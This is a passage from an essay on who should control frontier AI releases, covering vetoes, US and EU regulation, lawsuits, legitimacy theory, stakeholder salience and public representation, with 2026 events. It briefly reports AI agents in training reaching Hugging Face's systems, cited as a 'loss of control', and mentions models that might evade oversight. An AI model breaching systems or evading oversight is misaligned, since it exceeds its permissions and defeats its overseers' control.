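Giving evaluators the power to block a release might change which evaluators companies choose. A company has little reason to fear a strict evaluator it can overrule, but if that evaluator could cancel a release worth billions of dollars, the company would have a strong reason to look for a more agreeable one.

Suppose a developer produces ten dangerous models. A strict adviser would object to eight of them and persuade management half the time, stopping four. With a veto, the same adviser would stop all eight. But if the developer responded to the veto by appointing somebody who objected to only three, it would stop one fewer model than the adviser did without it. In this example, the veto is an improvement only if its holder would object to more than four of the ten.

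Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a supervisor's independence by asking who can dismiss the supervisor and "who pays the pension", and they want an outside body to run the common fund. Developers would then have a reason to influence appointments to that body, but one company would find it harder to control a body that several rivals pay for, unless they all wanted a lenient supervisor.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, since OpenAI gave a seat on a committee with real powers to someone who had publicly called its safety efforts inadequate. But the appointment came in the same week as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when public pressure was unusually high and a legal deadline was approaching. OpenAI might choose differently under less pressure.

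A contract binds only the developers that sign it. A developer facing a stop to years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues expect lasting supervision to require legislation.

### Washington's power over releases

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

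Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the administration's system as licensing in practice. That seems fair, because a developer whose product the government can remove for 19 days will probably want the government's approval next time, even if no statute requires it.

But the government doesn't have to use this power for safety. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, developers can't easily design their tests to meet the government's standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. The second motive is plausible, since a federal judge later found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.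 Export controls also do little about a dangerous model that a developer trains and uses only within the United States.

### State laws and attempts to override them

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework but gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eleven minutes' income for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. New York's legislature went further in 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after securing changes that brought it much closer to California's transparency law.

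In 2026 OpenAI backed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people and safeguards against biological threats. As the company describes them, the first two would help establish who is qualified to check a developer, but they don't give the checker a veto. OpenAI also says it wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules and will support state laws until Congress does.

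The Trump administration wants states to regulate AI less. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal broadband funding. An executive order can't override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress, which needs the House, the president and usually 60 of the 100 senators. The number of veto players in Washington makes a strong national safety law hard to pass, but it also helps protect existing state laws.

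### Attorneys general and the courts

State attorneys general can go to court without a new AI law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for a temporary injunction to stop it deploying new models without outside safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable. If a judge granted the injunction, the outside verifiers could veto deployments, which OpenAI's embedded evaluators cannot do. Nonprofits have gone much further and asked a California court to halt frontier development itself.

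California sued OpenAI in November, a year after its October 2025 agreement not to oppose the company's restructuring. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The lawsuit suggests that the agreement didn't stop the state from acting, although the state took months to sue after the breach. Courts usually act after something has gone wrong, or once someone has gathered evidence that it will. They can impose a lasting rule on a company, but they are poorly placed to decide within a few days whether a particular model is safe.

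### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators clearer authority. It requires frontier developers to have a safety policy roughly like the one OpenAI once adopted voluntarily, as Fortune explained in July. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

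A fine makes a decision more expensive but doesn't block it. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' sales. That is far more than California can usually claim, but the developer could still pay it. An order to withdraw a model from the European market is much closer to a veto, although the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

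The Commission also has less control over models before their release. OpenAI wrote a framework for European and Californian law, which it applies mainly to models deployed externally. It applies the framework to internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems were still in training and testing, so a veto over the finished product would have come too late.

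### The NSA's request

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

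*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies' response to a request from the NSA, announced no pause in the research. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The NSA had made a request but held no veto, so the companies could do part of what it wanted, decline the rest and continue the research without its consent.

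A government's request is still different from a campaign group's. The companies had seen the Commerce Department remove Anthropic's models six months earlier, so they had reason to wonder what might follow a refusal. As in the hypothetical dispute with a large customer, the government's leverage depended on how likely the companies thought it was to act and how much it could make them lose. The government has well-established legal power to control exports, but it is less clear that any law would let it order a private company to stop this kind of research at home.

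The NSA was in a similar position in the early 1980s, when it asked academic cryptographers to submit papers for review before publication. The system was voluntary, and researchers could publish even if the agency objected. In December the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She said nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, even a true veto over OpenAI and Anthropic would only delay the discovery of these weaknesses, and the next people to find them might not tell the government.

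## Legitimacy and urgency: whose claims should count

The NSA's power helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did part of what it asked in December 2026, but it doesn't settle whether they should have done more, or nothing. A thief who threatened to publish a model's stolen weights might get a faster response than the NSA did without having any better right to one.

People usually mark this difference by calling some demands legitimate. The sociologist Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) gives the standard definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions that some group shares.

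Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a cloud company approves of an AI developer because the developer is a paying customer. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand, or so familiar that nobody thinks to object. Courts have plenty of cognitive legitimacy, but frontier developers have less because a company that sells a product while warning that the technology might kill everyone is hard to fit into any familiar category.

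Suchman and three co-authors later revised the definition in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy et al., 2016). They dropped the word "desirable", which invited confusion with reputation, and described four states an organisation can be in. Shoppers take an old food company for granted, so for them it is "accepted". Inspectors who have just checked it consider it "proper". After an outbreak of listeria its legitimacy is "debated", and if people conclude that it should close or change radically, it is "illegitimate". The legitimacy of frontier developers is debated, since nonprofits have asked a court to halt their most advanced work while more than a billion people use AI.

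Legitimacy can also be a source of power. Deephouse and colleagues point out that many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with an illegal bookmaker, even at much better odds. A developer that lost legitimacy might lose recruits and customers in the same way.

### Authority and justification

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that somebody can carry out their will despite resistance, and authority as the legitimate use of power. A thief who wipes a developer's servers and a judge who orders the developer to delete a model both have power, but only the judge has authority.

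Weber thought authority depended on belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he named three sources of that belief: tradition, faith in a particular leader (which he called charisma) and trust in legality. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had legal authority. Sam Altman's influence over the staff looked more like charisma, although they also had financial reasons to follow him.

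In this sense legitimacy is a social fact that a good survey could measure. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) distinguishes it from moral justification by separating why people tolerate others' power over them from whether they should. Either can exist without the other. The public might accept a developer's release decisions only because it knows very little about the tests, and a whistleblower might be entirely justified even though most colleagues see them as disloyal.

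The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, arguing that power is legitimate when people could justify it in terms of their own beliefs, whether or not they currently think it legitimate. If most people believe that no company should be the sole judge of its own product's safety, a developer in that position fails by the public's standards, even if the public hasn't noticed.

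### Three attributes and seven classes

In their 1997 article, Mitchell, Agle and Wood collected the competing definitions of "stakeholder" and proposed a model of which stakeholders managers listen to. They call the priority that managers give to a claim its salience. They predict that salience rises with how many of three attributes managers believe the stakeholder has: power, legitimacy and urgency.

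A claim is urgent if it is time-sensitive, so that the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable, and also matters a great deal to the stakeholder. A bank whose payments have stopped because of a faulty model update has an urgent claim. A customer's request for a new colour scheme by Friday is time-sensitive, but it isn't important enough to the customer to be urgent.

The three attributes give seven possible combinations. The examples in the last column are illustrations, and managers at different companies might place them differently.

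| Class | Attributes | Predicted salience | Possible example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Hackers who could steal its model weights but haven't tried |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A university laboratory that it gives free access |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone protester outside its office |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Moderate | A major cloud supplier with no current complaint |
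| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Moderate | A thief who wants a ransom for stolen weights by Friday |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Moderate | Patients of a hospital whose systems its AI agent has just disabled |
| Definitive | All three | High | A court that has ordered it to withdraw a model tonight |

All three attributes can change, and managers or the stakeholders themselves may misjudge them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living beside a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. They have a serious claim on the plant but may not press it because they don't know about the danger. Anyone exposed to an undiscovered flaw in an AI model is in the same position.

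"Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience" gives the example of a demanding stakeholder who pickets alone with a sign saying that the end of the world is coming and a chemical company is the cause. The paper's model predicts that managers will ignore this person, and they surely would. The example is uncomfortable for AI developers because Anthropic's Evan Hubinger thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Under the model, a stranger with a placard could make much the same claim and be ignored, because the prediction depends on who makes a claim and hardly at all on whether it is true.

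### Moving between classes

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, local residents in Alaska had legitimate and urgent claims but little power, which made them dependent stakeholders. Mitchell and colleagues say they became definitive stakeholders when the state government and the courts took up their cause.

Similarly, the former employees and outside experts who opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan had relevant knowledge and limited time, but only the two state attorneys general could block the deal. Once these officials were negotiating over OpenAI's mission and the nonprofit's control, the company's managers had to give those issues high priority. The officials might have raised them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the critics contributed. When the officials agreed in October 2025 not to object, the critics lost the veto threat they had borrowed and were probably a dependent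 group again.

Gaining power by any available means doesn't always help a stakeholder. In Mitchell and colleagues' account, the African National Congress (ANC) began as a demanding stakeholder of companies in South Africa and became a dangerous one when it used force. It became a definitive stakeholder only after it gave up coercion and won legitimacy abroad, which brought it the support of the companies' investors. Protesters who sabotaged a data centre would get a developer's attention, but they would probably lose allies who could do more for them.

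### Attention is not entitlement

Mitchell and colleagues say explicitly that they don't argue for attending to one class over another. They want managers to identify dangerous stakeholders, for example, without acknowledging their demands as proper. (The article isn't wholly free of advice, since it assumes that managers should pay some attention to anyone with at least one attribute.)

It would be a serious mistake to read the table as a ranking of who deserves what, because it puts the thief demanding a ransom, the hospital patients and a supplier with no complaint on the same level. Legitimacy in the model is also only what managers perceive. If they regard a group as cranks, the group lacks legitimacy for the model's prediction, however strong its moral claim.

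### How well the model predicts

Two of the model's authors and a colleague tested it in *Who matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999). They used data from the chief executives of 80 large American firms and found strong support for the link between the attributes and salience. But the chief executives supplied the data themselves, and someone who has given a group a lot of attention may describe its claims as powerful and urgent partly to explain that attention. *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance* (Burton and Goldsby, 2005) repeated essentially the same study with managers of small businesses, and its results matched the original in some ways but not others.

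*Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reviews 57 articles on the model. It lists 13 that tested the model at a single point in time. These mostly support it, but they disagree about which attribute matters most. The study of chief executives found urgency among the best predictors, while another from 2007 ranked power first, then urgency, then legitimacy. If that order is right, a group that acquires power will gain more attention than one that acquires legitimacy, although the model counts each as one attribute.

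Evidence on whether managers' own values matter is also mixed. Agle and colleagues measured seven values and found that none changed the relationship between stakeholders' attributes and their salience. A 2010 study found that shareholders got the most attention when managers' values accommodated their concerns. So it is unclear whether an AI developer run by people who worry about safety would listen to different stakeholders or to the same powerful ones as other developers.

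Researchers have done much less to test the model's claims about how stakeholders move between classes. Khurram and colleagues found only one study that properly examined how attributes and salience change together over time. Two of the three reviewers wrote that study, and they concede that it relied on a series of snapshots.

### Does urgency belong in the model?

Neville, Bell and Whitwell (2011), in *Stakeholder Salience Revisited*, argue that urgency is irrelevant to identifying stakeholders. This is plausible, because a lone picketer can want something badly and soon without having a stake in the company. Urgency may still explain which stakeholders a company answers first. Khurram and colleagues partly disagree, because they think a stakeholder's persistence and assertiveness are hard to separate from the urgency of its claim.

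Neville and colleagues also object to treating each attribute as simply present or absent. A small customer with a minor contract and a fairly pressing complaint has a little of all three attributes, so the model makes it a definitive stakeholder and ranks it above a cloud supplier that could shut the developer down but has no complaint today. A sensible manager would rank the supplier higher. Neville and colleagues propose that salience should vary with the degree of each attribute. That would largely solve the problem, but it would also remove most of the clear boundaries between classes.

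Their other main argument is that the legitimacy that matters for salience is primarily the moral legitimacy of the claim. Pragmatic legitimacy largely overlaps with power, since a company that finds a supplier useful also depends on it. Other researchers quoted in the 2019 review distinguish a stakeholder's legitimacy from that of its claim and its behaviour. A stakeholder's reputation does not determine whether its demands are reasonable.

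Later researchers have proposed four more attributes: proximity, frequency of contact, status and organisation. Seven attributes would produce 127 possible classes instead of seven, which is too many for most managers to use. By March 2019 the original article had more than 12,600 citations. It is probably popular more because it is simple than because its predictions are precise.

### Four grounds for a rightful say

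A developer needs a moral argument to determine whom it ought to heed. Philosophers have mostly developed arguments of this kind for governments, which can imprison people, so they don't apply perfectly to companies. Four of these arguments come up repeatedly in disputes over AI.

Consent is one test of legitimacy. John Locke held that nobody can be subject to another's political power without agreeing to it. David Hume objected that nearly every state began in violence, not agreement. The test works better for companies, because shareholders choose to buy their shares. It works badly for public risk, since somebody who has never used a chatbot can't have agreed to the dangers of building one.

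A legal mandate comes from a recognised procedure, such as an election or a process set out in a company's charter. It can justify obeying mistaken decisions. John Rawls thought an institution could be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice. A mandate is weaker when the people a decision would hurt had no part in the procedure.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account of authority supports the claims of experts. In his view, one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directions would help the second act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding alone would. Critics reply that knowing best is different from having a right to rule. Raz answered that this shows only that knowledge isn't enough for authority, which leaves open whether authority requires it.

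The last ground is exposure to harm, which rests on the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle lends this some support, because it permits restrictions on liberty only to prevent harm to others. But the principle doesn't specify who may impose those restrictions, and exposure alone doesn't distinguish between claimants when nearly everyone is at risk.

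### A few researchers block a policy

Suppose a developer wants to give vetted biologists a version of its model with weaker filters, because the ordinary filters block useful vaccine research. The developer's eight bioweapons testers think the vetting is too easy to fool, and they say they will all resign if the plan goes ahead. The developer can't test its next model without them, so the managers drop the plan.

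The testers can appeal to expertise, and Raz's test seems to favour them, because managers who know little biology would probably judge the danger better by following the testers than by trusting their own instincts. Nobody else involved in the decision represents the people who might die in an attack. The testers are also only refusing to do a job, which needs much less justification than giving orders.

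One objection is that the testers know a great deal about viruses but have no special knowledge of how much risk is worth taking for a faster vaccine. Patients waiting for that vaccine are also exposed to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when lives are at stake, the evidence is robust and the democratic process is failing. Lives might be at stake here, but robust evidence is rare in a field that still disagrees about its methods. The same threat would also work for eight people who were wrong or who mainly wanted to protect their shares.

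The testers seem entitled to resign, to have their evidence taken seriously and to refuse to sign a result they think is false. None of this makes them the rightful judges of the whole policy. They would have a much better claim to that role if the company's rules had required their approval in advance, because their veto would then be based on a mandate as well as on how hard they are to replace.

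### An elected government wants weaker limits

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government's argument that elected officials should control the armed forces rests on a mandate that voters can give to someone else at the next election.

The appeals court accepted a practical version of this argument in September 2026. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), officials said commanders couldn't be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when needed, and the majority treated that uncertainty as a genuine security concern. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for what the company had said about AI safety.

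However, a mandate to run the armed forces doesn't extend to deciding what every company must sell. People abroad whom an autonomous weapon might kill have no vote in American elections. A government can also pursue a legitimate aim by improper means. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

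It helps to judge the stakeholder, the claim and the behaviour separately. The Pentagon is a legitimate body with a strong claim to choose its own suppliers, but neither fact justifies its attempt to frighten away Anthropic's other customers.

The government's position would be weaker if it demanded the removal of filters against bioweapons. Limits on surveillance of Americans mainly protect people who can vote on the matter. But a pandemic would spread to billions of people who have no vote, and one country's election doesn't authorise its government to accept that risk for them.

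### An unelected trust overrides shareholders

Suppose the Long-Term Benefit Trust has chosen a majority of Anthropic's board, and those directors delay a profitable model for six months. Most shareholders object because the delay will cost them billions of dollars.

Investors' consent is a good argument for the legitimacy of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They bought their shares after Anthropic warned that safety could conflict with profit, which is much closer to real agreement than anything most citizens have given their governments. The trust also has a legal mandate, and because its trustees own no shares, they have less reason than shareholders to ignore harm to outsiders.

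Shareholders could reply that their consent had limits, because many of them own shares through a pension fund and have never read a prospectus. Nobody outside the company elected the trustees, and the public can't remove them if they are careless or mistaken. Having no money at stake reduces one source of bias, but it doesn't make the trustees competent to judge the dangers of a model.

*Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 1,866 participants. How well an organisation seemed to fit a category was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people thought it proper. Official authorisation and endorsements also mattered, but less consistently. A trust that appoints a company's directors on behalf of humanity doesn't fit any common category, so the public might distrust it even when it acts well.

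The trust's claim against the shareholders is therefore stronger than its claim to speak for the public. It can hold shareholders to terms they accepted, but those terms don't show that the public would choose the same trustees or the same delay. The reason for the delay also matters. Shareholders could hardly complain if the model had failed a safety test, but they could fairly say they never agreed to delays based on the directors' dislike of a customer's politics.

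## Why a diffuse public is hard to represent

A diffuse public is a large population in which each person has a small or uncertain stake and no easy way to act with the others. The people exposed to the risks of frontier AI are about as clear an example as any. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, have a duty to act for humanity's benefit, but most people have no way to tell them how well they are doing it.

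The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often stay unorganised even if their members want the same thing. When a campaign for cleaner air succeeds, everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. Small groups have less of this problem because one member may gain enough from success to pay for the whole campaign.

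### Equal totals, unequal reasons to act

Suppose a safety rule would be worth $20 to each of 250 million adults and would cost each of five AI developers $1 billion. The total benefit and the total cost are both $5 billion, but only the developers have much reason to organise.

An adult who gives $10 to a campaign for the rule might raise its chance of passing by one in ten million. Since the rule is worth $20 to the donor, that increase is worth two ten-thousandths of a cent to them. A developer that spends $10 million on lobbying and lowers the chance by two percentage points saves itself $20 million on average. It also saves $20 million for each of its four rivals, who pay nothing. The developers therefore have a free-rider problem too, but each has enough at stake to lobby alone. If the developers raised $50 million together, campaigners could match it with $20 each from 2.5 million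 people, but each donor would be spending as much as the rule is worth to them.

Higher stakes don't help much. Suppose the rule instead lowered each adult's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one in 100,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the rule is worth $100 to each adult and $25 billion in total, five times what it costs the developers. The donor's expected gain from giving $10 is still a thousandth of a cent.

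Olson's theory is too pessimistic, since millions of people vote, give to charity or join consumer boycotts even though their own contribution almost never changes the result. Olson thought large groups survived mainly by offering benefits that only members could get, such as union insurance. The political scientist James Q. Wilson suggested that a "policy entrepreneur" could also rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal. He classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and thought those with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, like the rule in this example, usually need such a person. One of his examples was Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s.

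### Who spent money on AI politics in 2026

Contrary to what Olson's theory predicts, groups opposed to strict AI rules did not easily outspend groups in favour of them in the 2026 US midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
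| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Public First isn't much of a counterexample, because the public didn't supply most of its money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A frontier developer with its own interests was therefore the largest funder of the campaign for stricter rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the group had to agree not to spend Anthropic's money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts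 donations from Anthropic, OpenAI and the investors as industry money, and puts the total above $180 million.

The success rates aren't a fair comparison either, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. Using election records, Sledge found that the networks then largely avoided close races, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

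Some of the spending achieved very little. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. But a group that opposes new rules needs less success than one that wants them because, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

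### Should everyone affected have a say?

Campaigners often argue that the public deserves more influence than it has. Philosophers call the idea behind this the all-affected principle, and applied to frontier AI it gives a short argument:

1. People whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Decisions about frontier AI affect nearly everyone.
3. Therefore, nearly everyone should have a say in decisions about frontier AI.

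The first premise is too broad. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote on it. A defender of the principle can narrow the premise to interests that people have a right to protect. That excludes the suitors, since nobody has a right to marry a particular person. The narrower premise still covers an engineered pandemic, because people have a right not to face a serious danger that others create without good reason.

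The second premise is true of frontier AI as a whole but false of many of developers' decisions. A new colour scheme for a chatbot affects its users slightly and nobody else at all, while weakening its filters against bioweapons might affect people on every continent. The argument is much stronger for the decision about filters, so it supports public control over a limited set of choices.

The political theorist Robert Goodin would reject such a narrow list. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he argued that the principle is circular if it includes only the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who can vote. He concluded that the principle, taken seriously, includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everyone in the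 world. Even a developer's choice of colour scheme might then require a global electorate, because the same meeting could have decided to remove the filters.

Even if nearly everyone should have a say, they may not deserve an equal one. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. Those stakes may differ even if a model might kill everybody. A patient with a year to live may lose far more from a delay in medical research than a healthy person does, and may reasonably accept more risk. Such differences would be extremely hard to measure, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their own stakes.

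Eight billion people can't vote on each AI release, but the public could have a say without voting on releases or vetoing them. People could elect lawmakers who set a limit on risk and appoint someone to enforce it. However, most of the world's people can't vote for the lawmakers who matter most on this issue, and there is no world legislature.

One fallback is to let a small group decide but make it compensate any outsiders it harms. That could work for a faulty payment system, but it can't work for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the people it owes. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a risk.

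### Who may speak for people who can't reply

People who can't take part themselves need somebody to represent them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two formal tests of whether someone is a representative. Authorisation means people gave the representative permission beforehand to act for them. Accountability means they can make the representative answer for those actions afterwards, for instance by voting them out. A US senator meets both tests for voters in the senator's own state, but neither for a farmer in Kenya.

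Pitkin thought the two tests left out what representatives do in between. A good representative acts in people's interests and responds to what they want, and an elected senator may do neither. Someone can also do both without authorisation, but then nobody can easily remove them if they stop.

Michael Saward's idea of the "representative claim" fits unelected spokespeople better. He treats representation as a claim that others can accept or reject. When a campaigner tells a journalist that the public wants AI companies to slow down, the campaigner is portraying the public as well as making a demand. Members of the public can reply that they don't want this. Saward thinks the people being spoken for should be the main judges of the claim.

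How well this works depends on who they are:

- **Foreigners** can object, but American institutions have little reason to listen. About 96% of people live outside the United States. Their own governments can speak for them in treaty talks, and a market as large as the European Union can impose its own rules, but a small poor country can't do much to OpenAI.
- **Children** have parents who can vote, and they share most of their parents' interest in staying alive. They also have more years to lose. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes on their children's behalf, which would increase the weight of children's interests only if parents voted with those interests in mind.
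- **Future people** can't object at all. An optimist can claim that they would want faster medical progress, and a pessimist that they would want us to avoid extinction first, and neither will hear from them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. The commissioner can't block a decision.

Nobody can claim much authority from future people's consent, so it is better to judge those who speak for them by their arguments. There are several ways to check whether living adults consent, and they differ in what they reveal and what they can force a developer or a government to do.

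| Channel | What it shows | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | What people prefer when somebody asks | Nothing |
| Citizens' assembly | What a sample prefers after learning about the subject | Nothing, unless a government or company has agreed to be bound |
| Advocacy group | That some people care enough to work or pay | Nothing directly, though it can sue |
| Court | Whether a judge thinks someone broke the law | An order to act or stop |
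| Election | Which candidate people prefer overall | A change of lawmakers |
| Local ballot on a building | What residents want done at one place | Often a ban or a limit |

### Preferences and priorities in the polls

The 2026 polls show a clear and fairly stable majority against having a data centre nearby. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports a nationally representative August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Opposition was 76% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. Gallup had found that 70% of respondents opposed AI data centres in their local area. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76% of voters in NBC's November exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

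It is much harder to say how many votes this changed. In the same exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found only 1% said AI had driven their vote.

Both results could be right, because a voter can call prices, healthcare and data centres all major factors, then pick prices when asked what mattered most. The two polls also asked about different things, and somebody may worry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill without thinking about AI. The 56% is probably a poor guide to how many people would switch parties over data centres, and the 1% is a poor guide to how many would punish a politician who ignored them. Buchanan's own respondents said Democrats should crack down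 on AI companies, along with health insurers and drug companies.

Fewer of these questions concerned safety. Two thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, but they could have meant harm from job losses, cheating in schools or extinction. A 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults included a more relevant question, and 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so it had a motive to choose favourable wording, and "until it was proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. The question didn't cover how long people would wait or what they would give up.

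### Assemblies and company-run exercises

A deliberative assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study a subject. The organisers choose ordinary people partly at random, give them evidence from experts on different sides and let them discuss it. Ireland used one to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. Its 99 members recommended major changes in 2017, and about 66% of voters approved a repeal the following year. The government could have ignored the assembly's report, but the assembly influenced the decision because parliament took the report up and the constitution required a referendum.

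AI developers have run their own versions, mostly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and found it less biased than one trained on the company's own principles, and about as good at language and mathematics. Drawing on this research, the company later made a small change to the rules for its commercial models by adding a principle on respecting disability rights.

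That year Meta and Stanford University held a larger discussion with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and Meta treated the results as advice. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes. In all three cases the company chose the questions and kept the right to reject the answers. It did not ask participants whether it should train its next model, or how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

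Researchers call the worst public participation exercises "participation washing". Ajmani and colleagues cite a review that found many participatory AI projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. A developer could make its exercise more credible by publishing in advance which decision was open to public input and promising to explain any recommendation it rejected, but it would still be asking the public for advice on terms the company had set.

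### Advocacy groups and the November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971, five years after Congress passed the car safety law he had campaigned for.

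The public never authorised these nonprofits and can't dismiss them. Donors can stop giving, but that makes the nonprofits accountable only to people who already agree with them. The lawsuit doesn't require a public mandate, however. California lets private parties sue for unfair competition only if they have lost their own money or property. The nonprofits argue that they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from the companies' models. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The nonprofits are suing over their own losses, but the order they want would affect everyone who uses the companies' models.

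That order would be drastic, since Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They argue that the companies are violating public policy and creating a public nuisance. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* explains public nuisance as harm to public health and enjoyment. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the executives' statements about the end of civilisation and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

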